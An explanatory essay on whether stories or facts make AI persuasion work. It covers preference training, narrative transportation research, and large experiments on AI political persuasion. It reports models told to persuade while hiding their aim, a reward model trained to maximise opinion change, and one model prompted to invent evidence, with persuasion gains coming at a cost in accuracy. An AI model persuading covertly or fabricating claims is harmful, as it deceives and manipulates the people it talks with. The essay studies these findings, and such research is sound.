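# Stories and arguments in AI persuasion, and what preference training does to each

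## What counts as a story, an argument and preference training

People use arguments and stories to persuade one another. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write both, and a growing number of experiments measure how much their messages change people's views on politics, health and other topics. Companies also have people compare pairs of answers, then train the models to write more answers like the ones people chose. In some of these comparisons, people seem to mark down narrative writing, yet many researchers who study persuasion consider stories especially powerful. If raters do mark stories down, does training steer models away from a strong form of persuasion?

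The answer depends on what exactly the raters marked down, and researchers use the word "narrative" for several different things.

### Stories and arguments

A story, or narrative, is a true or invented account of connected events. Dahlstrom (2014), in *Using narratives and storytelling to communicate science with nonexpert audiences*, gives its three usual features: one event causes another, the events take place over time, and they affect particular characters. An argument is a message that openly supports a claim with reasons or evidence. *Investigating conspiracy theories in the light of narrative persuasion* traces the contrast between the two to Aristotle, who separated logic and reason from emotion, poetry and stories. Scholars long treated argument as a means of persuasion and narrative as entertainment, but researchers have challenged this division in recent decades.

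The difference is easiest to see when one message takes both forms. Suppose a town council wants support for lowering the speed limit on residential streets from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour. (The figures and the people here are invented.) As an argument, the message might run:

> The council should lower the limit to 30. In the four districts that tried it for two years, injuries to pedestrians fell from 41 a year to 27, while the average car journey took 40 seconds longer.

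As a story:

> Bernard Tully walks his granddaughter to school along Mill Road. One morning in March a van came round the bend at 50, and he caught her by the hood of her coat. For the rest of the spring they went the long way, by the canal, and were late most days. In September the speed limit came down to 30. They are back on Mill Road now, and she has started walking a few steps ahead of him.

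A reader who dislikes the argument can ask whether the four districts were typical, or whether injuries were falling anyway. The story makes no general claim to dispute, and the reader has to supply the conclusion that lower limits are a good thing. Dahlstrom describes the same difference in terms of reasoning. An audience applies a general finding to particular cases, but draws a general truth from a story's single case. People also judge an argument by whether it is accurate and a story by whether it is true to life, so they can accept two stories with opposite lessons.

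The two messages differ in content as well as form, because Bernard Tully's story contains no injury figures. This is a common problem in the research. de Lint, Roßmann and Vostroknutov (2024), in *Narrative influence on support of a public policy*, dealt with it by building stories out of arguments. They collected twelve arguments about nuclear power from Dutch media, asked 150 people how each one affected their willingness to pay for nuclear power, and wrote two stories of about 300 words around the most persuasive. One story was about climate change and the other about dependence on imported energy. The protagonists were a teacher and a gardener. In a game with real money, framed as paying for a new nuclear plant, people who had read either story contributed 18% more than people who had read no story. The stories evidently persuaded readers, but the study did not test whether they did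 so better than plain text, because no group read the same case written as an ordinary argument.

Outside experiments, many messages mix story and argument. A charity appeal may set one patient's history among statistics, and a lawyer may build a case on an eyewitness account. In *ARGUS*, Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026) studied such mixtures on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to dispute it, and publicly credit any comment that changes their view. One poster argued that "be yourself" is useless advice. A commenter replied that they had spent a long time acting like the person each date seemed to want, and that the advice sank in only after they had heard it from parents, friends and finally a date. The poster conceded. The comment is a story, and it is also evidence that some people need the advice.

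Readers do not always agree on what counts as a story. Nabhani and colleagues had seven briefly trained students sort 620 posts and comments into stories and non-stories. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.40, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Some students were consistently stricter than others, and the researchers concluded that it works better to treat being a story as a matter of degree. Two studies that compare stories with arguments may therefore classify the same text differently.

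### Story, continuous prose and anecdote

In research on human ratings, "narrative" can also refer to layout. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) analysed seven collections of ratings to find which features of an answer go with being chosen. In one collection, Community Alignment, the feature "uses narrative prose, not lists" lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 48 percentage points, with length held constant. Because the feature is about layout, this drop isn't evidence of a penalty on storytelling. One of the answers behind the feature sets out a cycling route down the California coast in numbered stages, and the rater explained that the list made the route easier to follow. The same route written as a paragraph would count as narrative prose, even though it would have no characters or plot.

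Narrative prose here means continuous paragraphs rather than lists. It only partly overlaps with storytelling. A paragraph that compares two pension plans is narrative prose even though it tells no story, and a story can also be told in a list, such as a diary with numbered entries.

A first-person anecdote is different from both. It is a short account of something the speaker claims to have lived through, so it is usually a story, but it adds a narrator who vouches for the events. A rater might object to a chatbot's anecdote about its commute, because a chatbot has no commute, but have no objection to Bernard Tully. Among the features that Movva and colleagues found, personal anecdotes have their own labels in ratings from Reddit and from PRISM, a collection of conversations on contested topics, and fictional storytelling has a separate label in a third collection. Raters favored some of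 these features and disfavored others.

Much of the dispute over AI and stories depends on this distinction. A model that has learned to favour bullet points may tell fewer stories, since few people tell a story in bullet points. That would be a side effect of a formatting preference rather than a sign that the model had learned to avoid stories, and it would require different evidence.

### How preference training works

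Preference training adjusts a model so that it produces more of what human labels favour. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the subject of a textbook by Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. With the speed limit as an example, it goes like this:

1. **Prompt.** A user asks, "Should our town lower its speed limit?"
2. **Two responses.** One or more models write two answers. Response A lists the injury figures in bullet points. Response B tells the story of Bernard Tully.
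3. **Label.** A person picks the answer they prefer. In most collections the label records the choice and gives no reason for it.
4. **Reward model.** Developers train a second model on many such pairs to give every response a score, with higher scores for the kind of response people chose.
5. **Adjusted model.** The original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

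The reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers response A:

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two responses, and only the gap between them matters. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A is one point ahead and 95% when A is three points ahead. Training adjusts the scores to fit people's actual choices. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the error for each pair as the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the response the rater chose. If the rater chose A, a reward model that gave A a 73% chance has an error of 0.31, while one that gave A a 27% chance has an error of 1.31 and gets a much larger correction. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model. *Provably Efficient Direct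 Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) describes how the method writes the formula in terms of the language model's own probabilities, so that the labels adjust the language model directly.

The label comes without a reason, so a single pair cannot show why A won. The rater may have liked the bullet points, wanted the figures, or found Bernard Tully irrelevant. Telling these explanations apart requires many pairs in which the features vary separately. Movva and colleagues add that a model can learn a feature that correlates with people's choices even if it did not cause them. If no pair in a collection sets a story against a non-story, the labels hold no direct information about stories, however many raters took part.

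Preference training is only one stage in making a model. Lambert describes it as mostly changing the model's style, with a smaller gain in ability. Another stage teaches the model to follow instructions, and another rewards correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. When a released model seldom tells stories, human preferences are therefore only one of several possible causes.

### How researchers measure persuasion

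A preference label records which answer someone liked better. To find out whether a message changed anyone's mind, researchers run experiments. They typically ask participants to rate their attitude from 0 to 100, randomly assign them to read a message or to join a control group that does not, and then ask again. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so the control group shows how far attitudes would have moved without the message. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final attitudes. If the control group ends at 52 and the readers end at 58, the effect is 6 points. Researchers can use the earlier ratings to adjust for where each person began, which makes the estimate more precise.

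The control group matters a good deal. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of experiments in this field, describes a study of propaganda written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Of the people who read one of its articles, 43.5% agreed with the article's claim, compared with 24.4% of those who had read nothing, so about 19 percentage points can be attributed to the article. Most such studies measure opinion straight after the message, and few measure it again weeks later.

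Asking readers how convincing a text was is easier than measuring whether it changed their opinions. Noels and colleagues count these ratings as indirect evidence, because a person can call a message persuasive and still keep their original opinion. Ratings can also mislead when researchers compare messages. An agreeable reader may rate every text highly and shift a little after each one. Ratings will then correlate with opinion change across readers, but the correlation won't show which text works better.

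A text may also move people who see nothing especially persuasive in it. In *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?*, Freeman, Tanase and colleagues (2024) gave 1,309 people in the UK information about a fictional new drug. Some read it as bullet points, while others read the same facts in a story about a writer searching for answers on behalf of a friend with the disease. Neither version was meant to take sides. Readers saw about as much intent to persuade in both, but average support for licensing the drug was 58.4 out of 100 after the story and 63.1 after the bullet points.

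That gap may not be due to the story form. The bullet points mentioned a "significant difference in the risk of blindness", while the story listed blindness among the serious side effects, and the researchers suspect that some readers of the bullet points missed the danger. Readers also found the story more emotional. Each person read only one version and nobody gave an opinion beforehand, so the result shows how the two texts differ in effect, but not how far either one changed readers' opinions.

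Asking an AI model to stand in for the reader is cheaper still, but has so far been less reliable. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared models' judgements with those of people who had said whether a reply changed their view. Agreement (kappa) was between 0.08 and 0.18, not far above chance.

These measures matter for training as well as research, because developers can train a reward model on outcomes other than preference. Noels and colleagues report one trained on whether debtors repaid, and another that picks the message most likely to persuade a particular person. Such training could favour a story that ordinary raters would have scored low.

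### Where the two main views part

One view is that stories persuade powerfully because they absorb an audience (researchers call this "transportation") and lower its resistance, so training that penalises them either makes models less persuasive or hides how persuasive they could be. Another is that AI models persuade mainly by supplying facts, so a model that rarely tells stories has lost little persuasive power. The two sides disagree first about whether stories move people more than arguments do. The answer may depend on the outcome measured. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), which pooled earlier experiments, found that statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on what people intend to do. The two sides also disagree about whether raters penalise stories or just text written in paragraphs, whether training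 removes the ability to tell a persuasive story or only the habit, and whether findings about human storytellers apply to AI. The case for giving story-based persuasion its own tests and rules depends on how these disagreements are resolved.

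## The case that stories persuade by lowering resistance

People can object to an argument while they are still listening to it. The case for stories rests largely on the idea that someone absorbed in a story thinks of fewer objections, so their views move closer to what the story implies. Much of the research on this idea builds on four experiments that Green and Brock reported in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000).

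### What transportation is and how researchers measure it

Green and Brock defined transportation as a distinct mental process that combines attention, imagery and feelings. They took the metaphor from the psychologist Richard Gerrig, who compared a reader to a traveller who goes some distance from home, loses touch with parts of it, and comes back somewhat changed. Someone deep in a novel may not notice another person entering the room. The reader may also lose touch with facts that contradict the story, which matters more for persuasion. Green and Brock expected the same process for true and invented stories, and for films as well as books.

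They contrasted transportation with elaboration, the kind of thinking that most persuasion research focused on at the time. A person who elaborates on a message thinks beyond it, checking it against their own knowledge, opinions and memories. A transported reader focuses on the story itself, so on this account they can concentrate very hard without evaluating anything.

Their transportation scale is a questionnaire of 15 statements, which readers rate on seven-point scales after finishing the story. Eleven apply to any story, including "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", "The narrative affected me emotionally" and, with the scoring reversed, "I found my mind wandering while reading the narrative". The other four are about how vividly the reader pictured particular characters or objects. Total scores range from 15 to 105.

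The scale picks up differences between texts. Green and Brock gave 38 students either a story about a girl's murder or a version of the same length in which a clown's bubbles give her a fit of giggles. The murder story scored 73.9 on average and the clown version 62.3. Scores barely correlated (0.09) with "need for cognition", a standard measure of how much people enjoy thinking, which fits the claim that transportation and elaboration are different.

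### Green and Brock's experiments

Three of the four experiments used "Murder at the Mall", nine pages adapted from *How We Die*, a bestseller by the surgeon Sherwin Nuland. A college student takes her little sister Katie to a mall, where a psychiatric patient stabs Katie to death. Nuland was describing how the body dies and did not argue anything about crime or mental illness. Green and Brock wanted to know whether readers would still adopt beliefs that the events imply, such as that stabbings are common and that psychiatric patients need supervision.

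After reading, students answered questions about these beliefs, rated the characters and filled in the transportation scale. Green and Brock then split the students into two groups at the median transportation score. Each cell below lists the average for the more transported half first.

| | Readers | Stabbings are common | Psychiatric patients need restrictions (0–120) | Liking for Katie (0–60) |
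|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 97 | 11.4 vs 10.3 | 95.9 vs 87.5 | 48.0 vs 43.0 |
| Experiment 2 | 69 | 11.1 vs 10.2 | 88.7 vs 85.9 | 48.0 vs 40.4 |
| Experiment 3 | 274 | 11.6 vs 10.8 | 97.5 vs 94.3 | 49.5 vs 43.4 |

In all three experiments, readers who were more transported held beliefs slightly closer to those the story implied. For beliefs about psychiatric patients, the gaps were about 7, 2 and 3 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and none was statistically significant in the main analyses. When Green and Brock pooled the experiments, the gaps were significant for every belief they had measured, including broad ones such as whether the world is just.

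Readers who already feared violent strangers might have found the story more gripping. To check, Green and Brock ran a smaller study in which 50 students gave their opinions five to nine weeks before reading. Those earlier opinions did not predict transportation, and students who were more transported changed their opinions more about psychiatric patients and about whether the world is just.

In Experiment 2, Green and Brock measured objections by asking students to go back through "Murder at the Mall" and circle any "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or made no sense. Persuasion researchers usually ask people to list their thoughts and then count those for and against the message, but this failed with the story because students wrote things like "Horrifying". The more transported readers circled 4.1 passages on average, compared with 10.5 for the less transported. Students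 who enjoyed thinking circled no more than students who didn't.

That is a large gap, but it comes from 69 readers who did the task after all the questionnaires. The task measured how much they criticised when asked, which may differ from what they thought on first reading. The causation could also run the other way, since a reader who notices an implausible detail early on may never become absorbed. The sample was too small for Green and Brock to test whether having fewer objections explained the difference in beliefs.

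Experiment 4 came closer to showing cause and effect. Some of the 258 students read "Two Were Left", a three-page story about a boy and his dog, starving on an iceberg, who each refuse to kill the other for food until a pilot rescues them. The rest read an unrelated story or none. Green and Brock told some readers of "Two Were Left" to read normally and others to look for words too hard for a fourth-grader (aged nine or ten), which lowered average transportation from 63.8 to 59.0. Students then rated their agreement with beliefs about loyalty and friendship on a scale from 1 to 7. Normal readers averaged 4.86, those looking for hard words 4.65, and those who had not read the story 4.50. On a 0 to 100 scale, the story moved normal readers by about 6 points, and looking for hard words removed more than half of that effect.

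Presenting a story as fact or fiction made little difference across Green and Brock's experiments. In Experiment 1, about a third of the students could not correctly say which it was, so the label may not have registered. In Experiment 4, students had to confirm the label before they started, and nearly all remembered it, but the beliefs of the two groups still did not differ. This fits Dahlstrom's point that people judge a story by whether it is true to life. An argument usually loses force when people distrust its source, and Green and Brock suggested that stories might therefore suit speakers with little credibility or no good arguments.

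### Two meanings of resistance

"Resistant to counterargument" can mean that a message brings few objections to mind while the audience takes it in, or that the resulting belief survives when somebody later makes the opposing case. A message can succeed in the first sense and still fail in the second. A reader who raised no objections to Bernard Tully's story has not worked out any answers to them either, and may abandon the new belief as soon as a neighbour points out what the new limit does to bus times.

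Green and Brock predicted that beliefs formed through stories would last longer than those formed through arguments. They did not test this prediction, because they measured everything in a single session and never showed readers an opposing message. The false notes are evidence about objections to the story itself, so testing whether the beliefs survive a later rebuttal would take a different kind of experiment.

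### How a story might lower resistance

Two later models explain how this process works in entertainment with a health or social message, such as a soap opera with a storyline about contraception. *Entertainment-Education and Elaboration Likelihood* (Slater and Rouner, 2002) adapts the elaboration likelihood model to stories. In this version, viewers who are absorbed in the plot and identify with its characters are less motivated to argue with the message. Emily Moyer-Gusé's entertainment overcoming resistance model, from 2008, keeps this idea but covers seven kinds of resistance, including resenting pressure, avoiding a message altogether, and believing that the danger it describes could never affect you. In her model, different features of a story reduce different kinds of resistance. Green and Brock's earlier account focused on transportation and treated attachment to characters mainly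 as a result of it.

All of these researchers expect stories to reduce counterarguing. Attention is limited, so a reader busy following events has less left for finding fault. Stopping to object also spoils the enjoyment. Green and Brock drew on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's proposal that people believe what they read by default and need effort to disbelieve it. Absorption would then protect a claim by taking up that effort. A story also leaves its conclusion unstated, which gives readers little to object to. Doubting that the van on Mill Road was doing 50 does not rebut the case for a limit of 30. If this account is right, stories should help most with people who already disagree, because people who agree have few objections to suppress.

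Identification with a character differs from transportation. A transported viewer may watch events as an invisible bystander, while a viewer who identifies with a character takes on that person's feelings and goals and sees events from their perspective. *Explaining the Effects of Narrative in an Entertainment Television Program* (Moyer-Gusé and Nabi, 2010) describes an experiment in which revealing the plot in advance affected transportation but not identification, while flattering or unflattering background about a character affected identification but not transportation. Slater and Rouner expected identification to suppress counterarguing, because a viewer has to stop taking the character's perspective to object. Moyer-Gusé added that living through a character's misfortune can make viewers feel that it might happen to them.

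Liking a character is a weaker explanation than either of these. Green and Brock found that more transported readers liked Katie more, but liking her appeared to explain the link between transportation and belief for only one of the beliefs they measured, whether crime pays.

Vivid imagery may persuade by making a story resemble personal experience, which tends to form strong attitudes. Green and Brock gave this as one reason why stories might persuade better than other messages. It might also explain the forgotten labels. The most common mistake was to remember the fictional version as true, perhaps because the scenes left concrete memories like those of real events. But the evidence for imagery on its own is weak. When Green and Brock analyzed the imagery, emotion and attention items separately, none of the three sets predicted beliefs consistently across experiments, although the full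 scale did.

The last mechanism is that a persuasive aim is harder to see in a story than in an appeal. People who feel that somebody is trying to control them often push back to reassert their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance. *Message effects on psychological reactance*, which pooled 33 studies published between 2005 and 2024, found that language threatening the audience's freedom increased reactance, with an average correlation of 0.20. Stories can avoid such language because they don't have to tell anyone what to do. They can also reveal their subject late. A driver who would throw away a leaflet headed "Slow down" might read a story about Bernard Tully and his granddaughter to the end before realising its purpose.

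### A test with a television drama

Moyer-Gusé and Nabi tested several of these mechanisms at once. They showed each of 367 American students one of two half-hour programmes about teenage pregnancy. One was an episode of *The OC*, a teen drama, in which Ryan learns that his ex-girlfriend Theresa is pregnant and he is probably the father. The other was a news-style programme with interviews of real teenage parents. The students answered questions right after watching and again two weeks later.

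Viewers saw less persuasive intent in the drama than in the news-style programme, rating them 2.8 and 6.3 on a scale from 1 (designed to entertain) to 7 (designed to persuade). Among those who watched the drama, viewers who noticed less persuasive intent reported less reactance, as did those who came to feel that the characters were like friends. Greater reactance was associated with weaker intentions to use contraception.

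The results on counterarguing were more mixed. Viewers who identified more with the characters argued back less, as both models predict, but viewers who were more transported argued back more. The coefficients were −0.18 for identification and 0.20 for transportation. (A coefficient of −0.18 means that viewers one standard deviation higher on identification scored 0.18 standard deviations lower on counterarguing, at the same level of transportation.) The two measures overlap heavily, and their links with counterarguing are statistically significant only when the analysis controls for the other measure. Without that control, the correlations with counterarguing were 0.09 for transportation and −0.07 for identification, and neither was significant.

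Moyer-Gusé and Nabi offer a plausible explanation for this surprising result. Highly transported viewers may have disagreed with what Ryan and Theresa did rather than with the message about pregnancy. The questionnaire asked whether viewers had looked for flaws or found themselves disagreeing, so it could not distinguish between the two. Green and Brock's scale even counts "thinking of ways the narrative could have turned out differently" as a sign of transportation. Alternatively, the theory may be wrong on this point, and viewers may object less because they lose their own perspective, not because they are absorbed in the story.

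Two other results fit the theory poorly. Counterarguing did not significantly predict viewers' intentions, although in the theory it is the main obstacle that stories remove. Transportation did go with less counterarguing among people who watched the news-style programme, which Moyer-Gusé and Nabi chose as the programme without a story. That programme was nearly as absorbing as the drama (3.3 against 3.4 out of 5). It profiled real people in trouble, so some viewers may have followed it much as they would a story.

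A well-hidden aim also did not guarantee persuasion. Women's intentions to use contraception rose slightly right after the drama, from 6.1 to 6.2 out of 7, while men's fell.

### How much stories lower resistance

Pooled results are steadier than those from any single programme. *Overcoming resistance through narratives* (Ratcliff and Sun, 2020) combined 15 effect sizes from nine experiments that compared stories with other messages. Stories produced 0.21 standard deviations less resistance. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person who got the story would show less resistance than a random person who got the other message about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

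A meta-analysis of 63 effect sizes from 25 studies found that people who were more engaged with a story resisted persuasion less, with an average correlation of −0.13. Engagement therefore accounts for under 2% of the variation in resistance between people. The correlation varied with the story's genre, length and medium, so the link may be considerably stronger for some kinds of story.

These results suggest that stories lower resistance, but only slightly. The average story does not stop people from thinking critically, and claims that absorbed readers are nearly incapable of objecting go well beyond the evidence. Such a small drop in resistance is also unlikely to explain most of a story's power to persuade. Stories may work partly through the feelings they arouse or the examples people remember, whether or not the audience objects.

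*The extended transportation-imagery model* (2014) pooled 132 effect sizes from 76 articles to test what makes transportation more likely and what follows from it. Green and Appel's 2024 review still lists reduced resistance among the processes that may result from transportation. Ma and Nan (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narratives*, found across 30 earlier reviews that stories were more persuasive overall, though the evidence was mixed when they were compared with statistics. This overall advantage does not show that stories persuade by lowering resistance.

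### Doubts about the evidence

Researchers typically measure transportation by self-report, as Fitzgerald notes in *Narrative persuasion*, and people may not be good judges of how absorbed they were a few minutes ago. In Green and Brock's first experiment, students gave their opinions before they rated their own absorption, so someone who had just agreed with the story's implications might have inferred that the story had been absorbing. Two of the questionnaire's 15 statements, "The events in the narrative have changed my life" and one about relevance to everyday life, also come close to measuring influence directly. Readers whom the story has persuaded have some reason to agree with both, so part of the correlation between transportation and persuasion is built into the scale.

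Most of the evidence also compares people who were more absorbed with people who were less absorbed, and these groups may differ in other ways. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 students read about a gay man who attends his college fraternity reunion. Those who found the story more realistic were more absorbed, as were those who already knew about its themes. Perhaps a story that matches what readers know seems realistic to them, and so both absorbs and persuades them, without the absorption causing the persuasion. Green and Brock's study that collected opinions weeks in advance makes it less likely that existing beliefs fully explain the link between absorption and agreement, but it does not rule out familiarity or realism.

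The obvious remedy is to assign people to be more or less transported, but this has proved difficult. In Experiment 2, Green and Brock told some students to read like an actor preparing for a role and others to look for difficult words. Transportation averaged 73.9 in the first group and 65.0 in the second, with ordinary readers in between, but the differences were not statistically significant. Some of the students looking for difficult words said they got caught up in the story and forgot the task. In Experiment 3, the acting instructions had no effect, even with 274 students.

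A defender of the theory can argue that these failures occurred because "Murder at the Mall" was gripping enough to override the instructions. Even so, the causal claim depends heavily on Experiment 4, which used a milder story and lowered transportation rather than raising it. The students who searched that story for words also remembered it slightly less well. When Green and Brock adjusted for errors on a memory test, the difference in beliefs between the two reading groups was no longer significant. It remained significant when they instead measured comprehension by the number of story elements in students' written thoughts. Overall, the causal evidence is encouraging but limited.

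Lower resistance may not always help the persuader. *Strategic Storytelling* reports three experiments on how stories reduce counterarguing, and concludes that adding a story to a set of facts can strengthen or weaken their effect. Perhaps an absorbed reader examines everything less closely, and so misses flaws in weak evidence but also gives strong evidence less credit than it deserves. If so, a council with excellent injury figures might do better to present them without Bernard Tully's story.

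A story can provoke the resistance it is supposed to avoid. Viewers of *The OC* who noticed a persuasive aim tended to report more reactance. There was no such link for the news-style programme, whose aim was plain from the start, although its viewers reported more reactance overall. Moyer-Gusé and Nabi suggest that people may resent a disguised attempt to influence them more than an open one. People can feel this resentment without forming an objection, so a count of counterarguments could miss it. In *Affective Resistance To Narrative Persuasion*, Appel examined emotional resistance alongside counterarguing in experiments on advertisements that tell stories, and warned half of one audience that the makers of the next story wanted to manipulate them. Outside the laboratory, learning who wrote a story could act as a similar warning. Readers who found Bernard Tully's story in a local newspaper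 might accept it as neighbourhood news, but feel differently on learning that the council's press office had written it.

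## The case that facts are what make AI persuasive

On the information view, AI persuades mainly because it can supply many relevant facts quickly. In theory, a story persuades by keeping people from forming objections, but a chatbot can also let people object and then answer them. If a resident says that injuries were already falling before the speed limit changed, the chatbot can reply within seconds with figures from districts that kept the old limit, then address the next doubt.

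The main evidence for this view is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had AI models try to change the political opinions of UK adults. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once.

### How the experiments worked

Each participant discussed one of 707 political positions. One was that the UK should reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Another was that police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public. Participants first rated the position on three questions, each from 0 to 100, and wrote down why they felt that way. They then talked with one of 19 models for 2 to 10 turns and rated the position again. The conversations lasted 7 turns and 9 minutes on average. Most of the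 control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, such as dogs or iPhones.

The researchers instructed the models to argue for the position without revealing that they were trying to persuade. For each conversation, they also randomly assigned the model one of eight prompts (here, instructions on how to persuade). The basic prompt was only to be as persuasive as possible. The table compares the other seven prompts with the basic one, averaged across all three experiments.

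| Prompt | What it asked the model to rely on | Difference from the basic prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | New facts, studies and expert opinion | +2.29 |
| Mega | Any mix of the other strategies | +1.37 |
| Debate | Many different reasons, plus rebuttals | +1.26 |
| Norms | Signs that other people agree | +0.04 |
| Storytelling | Personal stories with emotional detail | −0.02 |
| Moral reframing | The user's own moral values | −0.78 |
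| Deep canvassing | Questions and listening before any argument | −1.53 |

The basic prompt moved attitudes by 8.34 points and the information prompt by 10.60, or 27% more. That gain of 2.26 points is larger than the 0.43 points added by telling the model about the person it was talking to. It is also larger than the 1.59-point gain associated with a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training, across the models in the study.

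Telling the model to use stories made no difference on average compared with a basic prompt that let it choose its own approach (p = 0.92). People who talked to a storytelling model still moved by about 8 points. The margin of error on the difference between the two prompts was about 0.45 points either way, so a large average benefit from the storytelling prompt is unlikely.

That average may hide variation. The first experiment had two rounds of conversations, so there are four estimates of the storytelling effect: −0.64, +0.75, +0.32 and −0.80. None is statistically significant, but they differ slightly more than chance would usually produce. The gain of 0.75 came from conversations with a single model, the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The loss of 0.80 came from the third experiment, which mixed that model with GPT-4.5, a later GPT-4o and xAI's Grok-3. Storytelling may help some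 models a little and hinder others.

### Information density

To find out why the information prompt did best, Hackenburg and colleagues measured what they call information density, the number of fact-checkable claims an AI makes in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from all the conversations. Two professional fact-checkers then counted the claims in 198 messages, and their average counts correlated closely with GPT-4o's (0.87).

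The two speed limit messages illustrate the measure. The council's argument makes at least two checkable claims, one about injuries in four districts and one about journey times. Bernard Tully's story makes almost none, because nobody could look up what happened to him one morning in March.

Prompts that produced more claims generally persuaded people more. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points of extra persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but because there were only eight prompts, the plausible range ran from 0.09 to 0.99. Participants' own ratings provide a check that does not depend on an AI counting claims. After the conversation, they rated the statement "I feel like I learned a lot", and prompts that scored higher on it were also more persuasive (a correlation of 0.90).

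The pattern also held across models and training methods. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the experimental conditions, and for 75% among the models that AI companies had trained themselves. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The researchers treat the two as equal in size and different only in their later training, whose details are not public. Without the information prompt, the newer version made 9.4 claims per conversation and the older one made 2.9. A developer's training can evidently change a model's persuasiveness by more than any of the prompts did.

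Human persuaders follow the same pattern. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the average number of claims per conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, whether the persuader was a person or an AI. An unconstrained AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and a constrained version made about 12. If facts also explain why some people persuade better than others, AI's advantage may be mostly that it produces them faster.

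### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model on changes of opinion instead of preferences. Using 56,283 earlier conversations, they trained a version of GPT-4o to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the participant's opinion would eventually move. In new conversations, the chatbot itself was unchanged, but it drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

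With Meta's openly available Llama models, this added 2.32 points of persuasion and 1.15 claims per conversation. The smaller of the two Llama models improved from 5.9 to 9.0 points, matching the August 2024 GPT-4o. Models that companies had already trained extensively gained only 0.63 points on average. The researchers suggest that these models write more uniform drafts, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

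They also tried a more direct method, training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This added 0.42 claims per conversation but did not significantly increase persuasion.

So a reward model that learned from changes of opinion, rather than from ratings, still led to more facts. This does not show that such a model would reject stories, because all the drafts at a given turn came from the same prompt. The model never had to choose between a draft from the storytelling prompt and one from the information prompt. Testing that choice would require pooling drafts from several prompts, which the researchers expect would also make the method more persuasive.

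### The cost in accuracy

Most of what the models claimed was true. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to score every claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy, and 81% scored above 50. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The information prompt did so for every model in the third experiment:

| Model | Accurate claims, information prompt | Accurate claims, other prompts |
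|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 84% | 90% |
| GPT-4.5 | 72% | 82% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| Grok-3 | 45% | 73% |

The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims from the Llama models by 2.2 percentage points. The newer GPT-4o was much more persuasive than the older one, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Training on persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points without a significant gain in persuasion.

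The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most effective model, prompt and training method. Such an AI would move attitudes by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conversations.

The evidence suggests that false claims are a by-product of making so many claims, rather than what makes these models persuasive. A model prompted to produce twenty facts may run out of accurate ones. In some conversations in the second experiment, a prompt told a large Llama model to make up evidence whenever that would persuade better than the truth. The model was no more persuasive with this prompt than with the ordinary information prompt. However, the share of accurate claims fell by only 2.5 percentage points, so the two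 versions were too similar for a strong test. A comparison of all the conditions provides better evidence. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, having more false ones was never associated with more persuasion.

These accuracy figures probably miss the main way a story can mislead, which is by being made up. The researchers asked GPT-4o to extract claims that somebody could check without the rest of the conversation. An anecdote about an unnamed stranger would rarely qualify, so a model could invent one without lowering its accuracy score. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy is well documented for facts, but the experiments did not measure it for invented stories.

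### Do the claims themselves persuade?

The researchers randomly assigned the prompts but not the claims the model made. The information prompt also included instructions to sound authoritative, explain complicated points simply, use analogies and deal with misconceptions. Any of these instructions might have made the model more persuasive, and a model that follows all of them will also make more claims.

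The third experiment shows that the number of claims cannot be the whole explanation:

| Prompt | Claims per conversation | Difference from the basic prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 21.8 | +2.81 |
| Debate | 12.8 | +1.16 |
| Mega | 12.4 | +1.87 |
| Norms | 12.0 | −0.91 |
| Storytelling | 6.9 | −0.80 |
| Basic | 4.3 | 0 |
| Deep canvassing | 2.4 | −3.47 |
| Moral reframing | 2.1 | −1.82 |

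The norms prompt produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt but persuaded people slightly less. Storytelling also produced more claims and persuaded people less, although that drop in persuasion could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The kind of claim probably matters. The norms prompt asked for statistics on local support and for endorsements, and learning that 60% of your neighbours favour a policy gives you little reason to think it would work.

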